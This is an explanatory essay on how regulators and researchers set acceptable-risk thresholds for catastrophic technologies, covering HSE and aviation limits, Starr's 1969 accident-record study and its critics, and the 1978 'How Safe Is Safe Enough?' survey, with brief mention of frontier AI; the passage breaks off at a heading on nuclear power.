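# How much risk of catastrophe people accept for a technology's benefits

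## What an acceptable-risk threshold says

An acceptable-risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of a harm, above which an activity should not go ahead as it stands. Regulators set such limits for aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical works, which benefit many people but occasionally kill some of them. Even when the danger is very small, someone has to judge whether it is small enough, which means saying how much risk is worth running, for what benefit, and who gets to decide. Since the 1940s scientists and governments have faced the same question about technologies with a small chance of killing millions of people, or everybody, and the usual ways of setting a limit work much less well for them.

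*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two typical limits from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Each limit specifies a harm, a probability and a unit of exposure, and needs all three to be meaningful.

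Much of the vocabulary comes from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety. HSE wrote it for the general public after the head of an inquiry into a new nuclear station asked for guidelines on tolerable risk. It defines risk as a chance and its consequences taken together, but in everyday speech people often mean only one of the two. A racegoer who calls a high fence risky may mean only that a fall there would be nasty, whether or not a fall is likely.

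The permitted probability falls as the harm gets worse. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, lowers it by a factor of a hundred with each step up in severity. A failure that causes passengers some discomfort may have a probability of around one in a thousand per flight-hour. The limit is about one in 100,000 for a failure that might cause injuries, one in 10 million for one that could kill or badly hurt a few people, and one in a billion for one that would normally destroy the aircraft.

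### One person, or many at once

Individual risk is the chance that an activity kills a given person, usually stated per year. Societal risk is the chance that it kills many people at once. Suppose that 10,000 people live around a plant whose leaks kill one of them every hundred years on average. Another 10,000 live around a plant that never leaks but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of exploding and killing them all. Each person's risk of being killed is one in a million per year at either plant, and over a very long time the two plants would kill the same number of people. Few people would regard them as equally bad. Regulators show the difference with F-N curves, which plot, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least that many people.

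HSE suggested that scattered deaths attract less notice partly because everyone has to die of something. It also noted that, besides killing people, a large accident ruins land, spreads fear, and raises the question of who was responsible. So a regulator who looked only at individual risk would miss much of what people object to.

### Accepted, acceptable, tolerable, negligible

An accepted risk is one that people live with, whether or not they would approve of it if asked. An acceptable risk is one they are prepared to take more or less as it is. HSE distinguished this from a tolerable risk, which people put up with for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. A negligible risk is one that people ignore. HSE's example was lightning, which gives each person in Britain about a 1 in 10 million chance of death per year and leads people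 to take only a few simple precautions.

HSE attached numbers to these words. It found that the highest risk of death any large group of workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, with only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots above it. It made that figure the limit of what is tolerable at work. For a member of the public living near a plant, it set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to be about the average risk of dying in a road accident. It called a risk of one in a million a year broadly acceptable and saw no case for spending more to reduce it. Between the limit and one in a million, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE restated this framework in 2001 and says it has no intention of changing the principles (HSE 2025).

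The figure for workers is somewhat suspect because HSE based it on the risk workers already put up with, which does not show that they should have to. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) describes two people who live at the fence of the same factory. One is a middle-aged employee who chose the house because it was cheap and spared him a nerve-racking commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. A limit on individual risk treats them the same, although only the employee chose to live there.

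Fischhoff, a psychologist who has worked on risk since the 1970s, argued that people choose courses of action that carry risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. Somebody who decides to drive home accepts the danger of the road as part of that choice. The same person might take a greater risk to pass a slow car, or a smaller one by waiting until well after the bars have closed. Because a level of risk that seems fine in one activity can be horrendous in another, Fischhoff thought the phrase "acceptable level of risk" should probably be dropped. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had already concluded that no single all-purpose number could express acceptable risk for a society, since the right choice depends on the alternatives. On this view, a threshold is possible only for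 a particular activity, and only when its benefits are considered too.

The revealed preference method uses people's behavior to estimate which risks they accept. Around 1990, more than 5,000 people a year died on British roads, and people kept using them. An analyst can infer that people consider a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 worth taking in order to travel. Starr's 1969 study of accident records used this method. It avoids the difficulty of asking people about the risks they would accept, but it assumes that drivers know the odds and have another way to get to work.

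The alternative is to ask people how much risk they would accept, which measures their expressed preferences. The same driver, when asked, may well say the roads should be much safer than they are. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that people may have no settled view on unfamiliar matters, so small changes in wording can change their answers. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) revisits a 1978 survey of this kind, and pollsters have recently asked the public such questions about advanced AI.

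### The same hazard in different units

HSE quotes an old figure of one death per 25,000 hours of solo rock climbing. At that rate, someone who climbs alone for five hours every weekend, or 260 hours a year, has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. The risk looks modest per hour, but over a year it is about ten times the most that HSE would tolerate for a worker.

Flying is a better example of all the conversions because the data are good. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, publishes a "fatality risk", which is the chance that a passenger or crew member is in an accident that nobody survives. A crash that kills half of those on board counts as half an accident. IATA (2026) puts the average for 2021 to 2025 at 0.12 per million flights. Converting this to a risk per hour requires the average flight length. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial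 Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures for the world's jets in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight. Boeing leaves out propeller aircraft, which IATA counts, so the hourly figure is approximate. The last two rows below are for someone who takes ten flights a year and assume that flying gets no safer.

| Unit | Chance of death | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
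| Per flight | 1 in 8.3 million | 0.12 per million |
| Per hour in the air | 1 in 20 million | per flight, divided by 2.4 |
| Per year | 1 in 830,000 | per flight, times 10 |
| Per century | 1 in 8,300 | per year, times 100 |

For the same aircraft, the figure for a century is 2,400 times the figure for an hour, so anyone comparing two thresholds has to convert them to the same unit first.

Multiplying a yearly risk by the number of years closely approximates the total risk only while that total is small. If the chance of a disaster in one year is p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 over a hundred years, this is 0.995%, nearly the same as the 1% that multiplication gives. For a yearly risk of 1% over the same period, it is 63%, while multiplication gives 100%.

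The choice of unit also affects comparisons between activities. HSE's figures for the late 1980s work out at one death per 200 million kilometres for people in cars and one per 5 billion kilometres for passengers on British scheduled airlines, which makes flying 25 times safer per kilometre. But an airliner covers perhaps 800 kilometres in an hour and a car 50, so the risks per hour are within a factor of two of each other.

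The harm a limit allows also depends on how many people or machines it applies to. In aviation, the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit assumes a large aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, which together add up to one accident per 10 million flight-hours. If the world's jets had only just met that target in 2025, system failures alone would have caused about eight accidents that year.

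### Expected deaths

Analysts compare hazards of very different sizes by calculating expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing everyone equals 80 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance per year equals 8,000 expected deaths a year, about twenty times the 394 people who died on board airliners in 2025, according to IATA.

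When an event would kill everyone, the distinction between individual and societal risk disappears, because each person's chance of being killed by it equals the chance that it happens. Applied to such an event, HSE's maximum individual risk for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would permit a 1% chance of human extinction every century. But HSE set that limit for the people most exposed to a single plant, and expected everyone further away to run far less risk.

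Measuring risk by expected deaths makes a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a 99% chance of killing no one, exactly as bad as the certain death of 80 million people. A reasonable person might think the gamble much worse, because losing it would mean no later generations, while the death of 80 million would leave billions of people to recover. HSE called a total of this kind the "detriment" and thought it might one day help in choosing between coal and nuclear power. But it noted that nobody had agreed how to value things like political shock, and that a price on lives would have to allow for society's extra aversion to losing many at once. It preferred to keep the whole list of possible outcomes, with their probabilities, beside any total.

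### When the harm could reach everyone

All of these notions come from dealing with hazards that kill people fairly regularly. Even in aviation, with nearly 40 million flights a year, one or two crashes can noticeably change the annual fatality risk. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts it at 0.22 per million flights in 2021, 0.03 in 2023 and 0.17 in 2025. For rarer events, HSE had little evidence to work with. It estimated the chance of an air crash killing 500 people in Britain at 1 in 1,000 a year by scaling down a handful of cases from around the world. For a major accident at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames, it relied on experts' judgement of how often components fail, and it warned that some of its figures might be too high by a factor of up to ten. There is no record of events that end humanity, and there could never be one that people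 could use.

The probability is then an informed guess, and a threshold is only as useful as the estimate compared with it. If serious estimates range from one in a million to one in ten, a limit of one in a thousand can't settle whether to allow the activity. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged that estimates of the risk from AI were still highly unreliable, and advised companies to rely mainly on limits defined by what a system can do. Even in aviation, where data are plentiful, the FAA generally doesn't accept calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, and it also requires that no single fault be able to cause one.

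Aviation became safe largely by learning from its crashes. According to IATA, the rate of fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. This method can't be used for a harm that nobody can undo, so the limit on risk has to be right the first time.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis allows large gains for some people to outweigh losses for others because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Fischhoff rejected this and proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This standard is demanding even for a landfill. A technology that might kill everyone is harder to justify because it also endangers people who will never use it and people not yet born. No one could pay compensation afterwards. Fischhoff conceded that it is impossible to interview everybody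 about everything, and that the most one can hope for is general guidance on the tradeoffs most people would accept if they understood them.

HSE held that experts should supply the best estimates they can, but that the people who have to bear the risk should make the final judgement through public debate and Parliament. Koessler and colleagues similarly regard regulators as more legitimate than companies in setting limits for AI. Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways of reaching a decision (expert judgement, historical precedent and formal calculation) and found that each tends to favour particular interests and answers. They concluded that choosing among the methods was already a political decision about who should rule.

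## Starr's 1969 study of accident records, and its critics

In the late 1960s American power companies were ordering nuclear reactors in large numbers, and nobody could tell them how safe a reactor had to be. Engineers could always make one safer by adding a backup pump, thickening a wall or choosing a site further from the nearest city, but the money would then not be available for anything else. Chauncey Starr, who had run a reactor-building company before he became dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that society had already settled many such questions without a vote. Americans had lived for decades with cars, aircraft and coal mines, and when one of these killed too many people, somebody eventually changed the design or the law. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", which *Science* published in 1969, Starr argued that society reaches an acceptable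 balance of benefit and cost through this process of trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can work out the balance from accident statistics and apply it to a technology too new to have any.

Starr's argument depends on two assumptions, which Otway and Cohen (1975) quote in *Revealed Preferences* before testing his results. One is that national accident records are adequate for finding consistent patterns in how many people die using technology. The other is that the preferences behind those patterns are "sufficiently enduring" to be used for prediction. Starr counted only deaths, so his figures leave out injuries, damage and fear.

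### What Starr counted

Starr expressed risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure. If a million hunters each spend a hundred hours a year in the woods, and a hundred of them die there, hunting kills one person per million person-hours. Starr chose the hour over the year because it seemed closer to how a person decides whether to do something, a reason he repeated in a 1980 article with Chris Whipple, which Kunreuther (1982) reprinted in the seminar volume *Risk*.

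Starr's use of risk per hour of exposure affects the results. Someone who lives beside a power station is there for up to 8,760 hours a year, while a keen climber may spend 260 hours climbing. If both have the same chance of dying in a year, the resident's risk per hour is up to 34 times lower. People tend not to choose the hazards they face round the clock, so some of the gap that Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks may come from measuring risk by the hour.

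Starr measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For an activity people chose, he used the amount an average participant spent on it, and for one they had little choice about, he used the amount it added to an average person's income. The second calculation could be very indirect. To value electricity, he asked how much of the national product would disappear without it. Because national product tends to rise with energy use, he based his estimate on the share of American energy that went into making electricity, which he took to be about 35%. He put the benefit at about $1,000 per person per year, almost a quarter of national product per person.

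Starr plotted activities such as hunting, skiing and private flying as voluntary, and motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards as involuntary. Treating driving as involuntary is defensible because by the 1960s many Americans could not get to work without a car. His classification of airline travel is more debatable, and it matters because the involuntary group has only four points.

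Starr plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal multiples. If risk R rises as some power n of benefit B, then log R = n log B + a constant, and the points fall on a straight line with slope n. He saw two roughly parallel lines with a slope of about three, and the voluntary line was about a thousand times higher than the involuntary one. He also based the slope on data from American miners, whose pay ranged from about $2.00 to $4.50 an hour and whose accident rates seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the wage.

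### The findings, and the cube rule at work

Starr concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He described the acceptability of a risk as "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits (real or imagined)". He also thought people use the death rate from disease as a "psychological yardstick" for how much other risk to accept.

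Starr based his use of the death rate from disease as a yardstick on graphs of how risk and use had changed over time. Between 1900 and the 1960s, the chance of dying per hour in a car fell and the share of Americans using cars rose, until nearly everybody used them. The risk then levelled off slightly below the death rate from disease. Because so many people were involved, Starr took this to be "a true societal judgment". At the time, a little under 1 in 100 Americans died each year, mostly of disease, or about one person for every million hours lived. Starr also applied the yardstick to the Vietnam War and, assuming that the country expected some long-range benefit from it, found its risk to society as a whole not very different from that of disease.

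Starr's cube rule is his most important finding for technologies with large benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death from a technology worth $1,000 a year to each of them. Under the rule, they would accept eight times the risk if the technology were worth twice as much, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The last column below divides the benefit by the risk, which gives the price people in effect accept for a life.

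| Benefit per person per year | Accepted chance of death per year | Implied price of one life |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 billion |
| $2,000 | 1 in 125,000 | $250 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $20,000 | 1 in 125 | $2.5 million |
| $100,000 | certain death | $100,000 |

Nobody would take the deal in the table's last row, and Starr never suggested that anyone would, but it shows what the cube rule implies. In ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the price of a life stays the same, so the acceptable risk doubles when the benefit doubles. Under the cube rule, the acceptable risk rises eightfold, so the price of a life falls to a quarter. People would then value their lives less when a technology offered more, and it is hard to see why they should. The rule may describe something about a handful of activities with middling benefits, but extending it to a technology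 worth ten or a hundred times as much means relying entirely on the slope.

The disease yardstick would cap the risk allowed by the cube rule at 1 in 100 a year, which the example reaches at a benefit of about $21,500. That ceiling is very high. It is also an average over all ages, and most people who die of disease are old. For a ten-year-old, a new risk equal to that average would be many times the risk of dying from everything else combined.

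### Otway and Cohen's refit

By the mid-1970s people were citing Starr's results as if they were laws of behaviour, often without his caveats. Otway and Cohen, working on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and an Austrian research institute, were struck by how neat the mathematics was for such a rough method. They kept Starr's data and calculations and refitted the lines by computer.

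Otway and Cohen began with the miners. A miner's whole wage can't be payment for danger, since people in safe jobs get paid too. They therefore subtracted about $2.00 an hour, their estimate of the going rate for the basic work in 1967, and compared accident rates with what was left. The cubic relation disappeared, and risk rose roughly in a straight line with the extra pay. The same accident rates can fit both a cubic relation to the whole wage and a linear one to the extra pay. For example, a miner on $4.00 an hour earns 1.6 times as much as a miner on $2.50, and 1.6 cubed is about 4. Subtracting $2.00 from each wage leaves $2.00 and $0.50 in extra pay, a ratio of exactly 4. The linear relation is what one would expect if miners required the same amount of extra pay for each added unit of risk.

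Even the premium is probably only partly payment for danger. In manuals on setting industrial wages, a job's hazards accounted for at most 10% of pay, or 40 cents for a miner earning $4.00. Large coal mines also generally paid better than small ones but had fewer accidents, the opposite of what we would expect if wages compensated for risk. Connolly and Mazur had earlier repeated Starr's comparison with other kinds of mining and with data from several states, and they concluded that the evidence did not support any general relationship between wages and accidents.

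For the voluntary activities, the best fit to Starr's own points gave an exponent of 1.8 rather than Starr's 3. The involuntary line included a point for natural hazards, which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the benefit axis, since natural hazards bring no benefit. Without that point, the line rested on three points and its exponent was about 6. If a benefit doubles, the accepted risk is multiplied by 3.5 with an exponent of 1.8, by 8 with an exponent of 3, and by 64 with an exponent of 6. If the benefit rises tenfold, the accepted risk is multiplied by 63, a thousand and a million respectively.

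Two lines with such different slopes cross, so they don't support a constant thousandfold gap, since a fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk requires parallel lines. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, the ratio changes by a factor of about 16,000 for every tenfold change in benefit, and there is no gap where the lines meet. Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to matter a good deal to people, but they offered no replacement ratio because they thought any number for the effect drawn from these data would be speculation.

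Otway and Cohen also tried moving one of Starr's points, the one for electricity, which he had valued at about $1,000 per person. They took the product of the whole American electricity, gas and sanitary services industry, $25 billion a year, and noted that even if all of it were due to electricity, the benefit would be only about $100 per person. They did not claim that this figure was better. It leaves out everything people get from electricity beyond what they pay for it, while Starr's method credits electricity with output that people might partly have produced in other ways. But under the cube rule, a tenfold disagreement about the benefit becomes a thousandfold disagreement about the acceptable risk, which is as large as the whole difference between voluntary and involuntary risk in Starr's analysis.

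American cars became safer as their use grew about sevenfold, but disposable income per person also roughly quadrupled after inflation over the same period. People may have bought cars because they could at last afford them, and hardly thought about the accident rate. Starr had not said that falling risk caused the growth, but Otway and Cohen worried that his graphs would give readers this impression.

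Starr commented on a draft of Otway and Cohen's paper, and they were careful to say that they were not attacking his work in general. They concluded that his results were excessively sensitive to assumptions and to the handling of data, and that simple mathematical relationships of this kind probably do not exist. They seem right about the numbers, but refitting eight or so points cannot show that benefit has no influence on what people accept. Otway and Cohen thought that it clearly has some, through perceptions and social pressures that no one had yet worked out. Their refitting discredits Starr's exponent of three and his factor of a thousand, but it only weakens his qualitative findings that people accept more danger for more benefit and less when others impose it.

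The geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticized Starr's logic rather than his data in *Note on Starr's analysis*, a single undated page. He would have said that an activity's value to the people who take part equals the money they spend on it plus the danger they accept. Starr seemed to be claiming that spending and danger rise together, but Lederberg saw no general reason why they should. His equation may even imply the opposite. If two sports are worth the same to the people who do them, the more dangerous one should attract less spending, because the danger already accounts for part of that value. Lederberg did grant that where an activity's danger varies a lot and spending on it hardly changes, the danger is probably not a large part of what people give up for it.

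He also pointed out that some people like danger. A climber may pay for the risk, which makes it partly a benefit. And he asked where one activity ends and another begins, since an analyst who groups all knives together will get different accident rates from one who sorts them by length and sharpness.

### Did people accept these risks?

Starr's method works only if trial and error has gone on long enough that the risk people accept is also acceptable. His own graph of motor vehicle risk makes it hard to tell when that has happened. The risk per hour fell for decades while people kept driving, so an analyst using the 1920 figure would have inferred a much more tolerant public than one using the 1960 figure. Airlines have also kept getting safer since then, while people continued to fly.

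Starr and Whipple themselves explained why the correction can be slow. When a machine breaks down and the company that runs it bears the losses, word spreads inside the company and engineers quickly change the design. When the harm falls on outsiders, it is harder to put a cost on, and the feedback is "cumbersome and slow". The physicist Alvin Weinberg, writing in the same volume, was a little more hopeful. He pointed out that the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania and the maker of its reactor lost the most from the 1979 accident there, and he expected the whole industry to be more careful as a result. But he did not think the market could keep public risk at an acceptable level without government. If the market can't, accident records reflect the strength of the regulators as well as the public's wishes.

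Some people in the records had no say in the risks they faced. In Fischhoff's example, a child whose parents could not afford to move away from the factory adds to the statistics of accepted risk in the same way as the employee who chose the house. American conscripts in Vietnam added to them too. Starr was aware of the problem, and warned that authorities and dogma can distort what the public accepts. It seems difficult to correct for this using the records alone, because they count a death the same way whether the victim was content with the risk, unaware of it or unable to escape it.

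Otway and Cohen also argued that people take up an activity for prestige, company or excitement, and may barely consider the physical danger. If so, a regulator can't infer from their behaviour how much risk of death they are willing to accept.

Ignorance of risks is common enough to be a problem by itself. Starr and Whipple cite a study by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. The largest estimates were about 10,000 times the smallest, while the largest true figure was nearly a million times the smallest. Otway and Cohen point out that people acted on the risks they perceived, not the actual risks in Starr's records.

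Kunreuther, an economist who studied how people protect themselves against unlikely disasters, wrote that fewer than 20% of the people in American private cars were wearing seat belts, although all the cars had them and accidents had killed 47,700 people in 1977. Slovic, a psychologist, and his colleagues noticed that the chance of a crash on any single trip is so small that buckling up may well seem pointless, but over a lifetime of driving it is large enough to matter. They expected that more people would wear belts if they thought about the lifetime risk. If they were right, low belt use doesn't necessarily show that Americans thought the extra safety not worth the bother, because the same driver's revealed preference depends on whether he is thinking about one trip or all of them. Starr had chosen to measure risk per hour because that is close to how people think when they decide, which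 may be a reason to distrust the measure.

Sometimes even the people who create a risk don't know about it. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough, in the north of England, killed 28 people. The sociologist Barry Turner, in another chapter of Kunreuther's volume, noted that the company held more than 360,000 gallons of flammable liquids on a site licensed for 8,500. Yet the official inquiry found that the company was conscious of safety and had not knowingly put production first. Turner argued that its managers had scarcely imagined an explosion on that scale. People living nearby can hardly be said to have accepted the risk, but before the explosion a statistician would have recorded them as content to live beside the plant.

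Starr's 1969 method averages risks and benefits, so it does not show who bears the risks or who receives the benefits. He divided deaths by total hours of exposure and benefits by the number of people involved. A power station that supplies ten million people and endangers the ten thousand who live closest therefore appears to pose a small risk for a large benefit, and the result would be the same if the risk were spread evenly over all ten million. The neighbours get no more electricity than anyone else. By 1980 Starr and Whipple were asking whether a full account of a technology's costs should list who receives the benefits, who bears the harm, where they live and when.

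### Disasters missing from the record

Starr's analysis concerns accidents that happen often enough to count. Reactors prompted the study, but the reactor accident people feared most had not happened. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a type of plant had a 1% chance of disaster per plant-year, it would still have a 37% chance of running for a hundred plant-years without one. Even at 3%, the chance would be about one in twenty. A record that long rules out a really bad design, but it can't distinguish between a yearly risk of one in a hundred and one in a million, which is the difference regulators care about.

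A single accident also provides little evidence of how likely such accidents are. Starr and Whipple made this point about Three Mile Island, although they said it greatly affected politicians and the public.

Even if the probability were known, Starr's unit would not distinguish many small accidents from one catastrophe with the same average death toll. Starr and Whipple quote an example from the physicist Richard Wilson. Small accidents around the world kill about 2 million people a year, or 4 billion over 2,000 years. The world tolerates this, in the sense that life goes on and new people are born. Wilson thought a single accident that killed 4 billion people, then the entire world population, would be unacceptable even if it happened only once in 2,000 years, because there would be no recovery.

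The two cases have the same death rate per person-hour, so they would sit at the same point on Starr's graph. In each, a person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying per year, or one death per 17.5 million person-hours. That is about one-twentieth of the death rate from disease, so by this measure alone, an activity with nearly a 5% chance of ending humanity each century looks comfortably safe. But Starr's records come entirely from accidents that left most people alive, and there is no reason to think that people's tolerance for such accidents predicts their tolerance for a risk of extinction.

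The premise of trial and error fails here as well, because nobody would be left to make the correction.

### Starr's later position

By the time Starr and Whipple wrote "Risks of Risk Decisions", Starr had moved to the Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research body, and public opposition to nuclear power was well established. The article partly defends numerical limits and partly tries to explain why so many people rejected technologies that looked acceptable on the numbers.

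Starr and Whipple's explanation starts from a difference between a society and a person. A government may reasonably treat a risk as bad in proportion to its size, so that twice the chance of death is twice as bad. For the person who might die, the risk gets worse much faster than that, and becomes infinitely bad as death approaches certainty. Starr and Whipple therefore accepted that multiplying probabilities by a fixed price of life doesn't fit how individuals judge danger to themselves. They expected conflict where the two judgements differ, and expected the individual judgement often to win. Congress, for example, had thrown out a rule that stopped cars from starting until the occupants fastened their seat belts, and had prevented a ban on the sweetener saccharin, because voters disliked both.

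In 1969 Starr treated past behaviour as a fairly direct guide to what the public wants. In his later work with Whipple, he treated it as one source of evidence among several, alongside the surveys that Fischhoff and colleagues had begun in 1978. Starr and Whipple also accepted that the features of a risk matter as well as its size, and they identified the potential for catastrophe and the lack of personal control as the best predictors of public controversy.

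They kept the yardsticks, however. They proposed a lower limit at the death rate from natural hazards, below which regulators need not worry, and an upper limit at the average death rate from disease, above which a risk is unacceptable. Between them, the permitted risk would rise with the benefit. Part of the appeal was practical. Congress had told some agencies to aim for zero risk, which is impossible, and others to prevent "unreasonable" risk without defining it. Spending per life saved varied widely from one hazard to another, so the same money could have saved more people. A published limit would also let engineers find the cheapest way to meet it, instead of installing whatever equipment a regulator specified.

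Starr and Whipple's most interesting argument is that people who disagree about nuclear power mostly disagree about the facts. They cited a study of public attitudes in which different beliefs about the probability of an accident accounted for most of the disagreement. If that is so, putting better values into a cost-benefit analysis will not settle the dispute, and a limit on the risk itself at least directs the debate to what people are arguing about. But the limit is worth little until somebody settles the probability. Starr and Whipple admitted this, noting that many risk estimates contain a lot of judgement, that experts disagree about methods and about each other's honesty, and that a limit needs a standard of proof for deciding when a technology has met it. They left that standard to the responsible agency, and did not say how an agency should apply one to an accident that has never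 happened.

They closed by saying that the balance between individual and group judgements is normally struck through politics and is "not amenable to quantitative analysis". That is a large concession to the critics, because it makes the limits a tool that may help to keep political arguments short, rather than something the public has already agreed to.

Otway thought that even this claimed too much. In a chapter with the decision analyst Detlof von Winterfeldt, printed directly after Starr and Whipple's article, he complained that experts had reduced a complicated social question to a calculation of deaths. People had opposed water fluoridation, contraceptives and supersonic airliners for reasons that included religion, politics and who holds power, as well as safety. Many technologies that passed the numerical tests had still met strong opposition, and Otway and von Winterfeldt took this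 as evidence that the tests missed something. A defender of Starr could say the opponents were wrong about the danger, but the two replied that it is just as easy to accuse the experts of building their own interests into the model.

Starr's critics wanted to find out first which features of a technology people care about when they judge it, rather than choosing a standard of rationality and then faulting the public for not meeting it. Accident records don't contain that information, so researchers had to ask people.

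## Asking people how safe is safe enough, 1978 to 2016

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs published "How Safe Is Safe Enough?". Starr had tried to answer that question from accident records, but they doubted the assumptions behind his method and asked people directly. Their 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation that informs Americans about public issues, and members' husbands.

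The participants judged 30 activities and technologies. These included large systems such as electric power, railways, commercial aviation and nuclear power, as well as jobs like police work, sports like skiing, swimming and hunting, medical treatments, and products like food colouring, spray cans and handguns. This variety let the team look for patterns across many kinds of hazard. The approach became known as the psychometric method because it borrows techniques that psychologists use to measure sensations and attitudes.

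### The questionnaire

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 and kept as close as they could to the original instructions. Participants first read that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", and that it resembled voting on a law about handguns or nuclear power, which people also do without having all the facts.

One group then judged benefits and another judged risks. Each person put the 30 items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as beneficial or risky as the lowest item. People judging benefits had to count jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignore harm. For swimming, they had to include the work of making and selling swimsuits but not drownings. People judging risks had to consider the chance of dying, including indirect deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations.

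Everybody then said whether each activity's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Those who found it too high said how many times safer the activity would have to become, and those who thought it could be riskier said how many times riskier. The researchers divided the risk score by the average answer to get an acceptable risk score. In 2013, for example, motor vehicles had a risk score of 50 and people wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.

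The instructions described an acceptable risk as one that is "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth restricting or changing the activity. Under this definition, people who think a simple law would make cars much safer should ask for much safer cars, however much they value driving. The score therefore mixes how much risk people would accept for a benefit, which is what Starr wanted to know, with how easily they think engineers and legislators could reduce that risk.

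Finally, everybody rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Four were about the people exposed: whether they take the risk voluntarily, whether they know how large it is, whether skill or care can protect them, and whether death comes at once or years later. The other five were how well science understands the risk, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

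### The League members' answers

The League members saw little systematic relationship between an activity's risks and its benefits. If Starr was right that trial and error had already balanced the two, they should have seen the riskier activities as more useful. In half of their answers they judged an activity too risky as it stood, in 40% they judged its risk acceptable, and in 10% they said it could be riskier. In general, the riskier they thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced.

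In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed the surveys that followed and found the same dissatisfaction. They inferred that people don't think markets and regulators have balanced risks and benefits properly. This is evidence against treating accident records as a sign of the risks society has agreed to accept. It is perhaps weaker than it looks, because people can ask for a safer world on a questionnaire without giving anything up, even when the instructions mention what it would cost.

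Benefit did matter when the team looked at acceptable risk instead of present risk. The correlation between benefit and acceptable risk was 0.42 among people who judged risks first and 0.31 among those who judged benefits first. Squaring these correlations shows that benefit accounted for about 18% of the differences in acceptable risk in the first group and 10% in the second. The relationship runs in the same direction as Starr's, but it is too weak to yield his cube rule.

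The trade-off became clearer when the team allowed for the nine characteristics. For the same benefit, people would accept more risk from an activity that was voluntary, familiar, controllable and well understood. Starr had singled out voluntariness, but the survey suggests that these traits tend to occur together, which makes his factor of a thousand even harder to interpret. Skiers, for example, choose to ski, but they also know the slopes and can slow down. Thirty activities are too few to tell which of these traits makes people tolerate the danger.

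Voluntariness was almost unrelated to how risky the League members thought an activity was (a correlation of 0.08). Perceived risk was much more closely related to dread and to the chance that a mishap would be fatal. So people can agree that two activities are equally dangerous and still want the government to act on only one of them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Many of the nine ratings rise and fall together, so one often predicts another. Researchers measure this overlap with factor analysis, which calculates a few underlying scales, or factors, that can approximately reproduce all nine ratings. Each rating has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two go together. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in that rating that the factor accounts for.

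In 1978, two factors accounted for 80% of the differences in how people rated activities. Unfamiliarity accounted for 59%, and was high for activities people rated as new, involuntary, hard to control and poorly understood, with effects that might take years to appear. Dread accounted for 21%, and depended mostly on how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and less on gut feeling and the potential to kill many people at once. The team originally called these factors "technological risk" and "severity", and the names used here came later.

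Catastrophic potential had a loading of 0.62 on unfamiliarity and 0.55 on dread, so each factor accounted for about a third of the variation in it. This makes sense because the activities that can kill hundreds of people are mostly large systems that strangers design and run, so the people at risk can't control them and often don't understand them. When such a system fails badly, the people caught in it usually die. A mountain climber can also die, but alone, and from a danger climbers have known about for centuries. A new technology with catastrophic potential is likely to score even higher on unfamiliarity, because nobody has yet seen its worst accident.

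Of the two factors, dread better predicts what people want from government. Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople see hazards that score higher on dread as riskier, want their risks reduced more, and favour stricter regulation of them.

### Nuclear power

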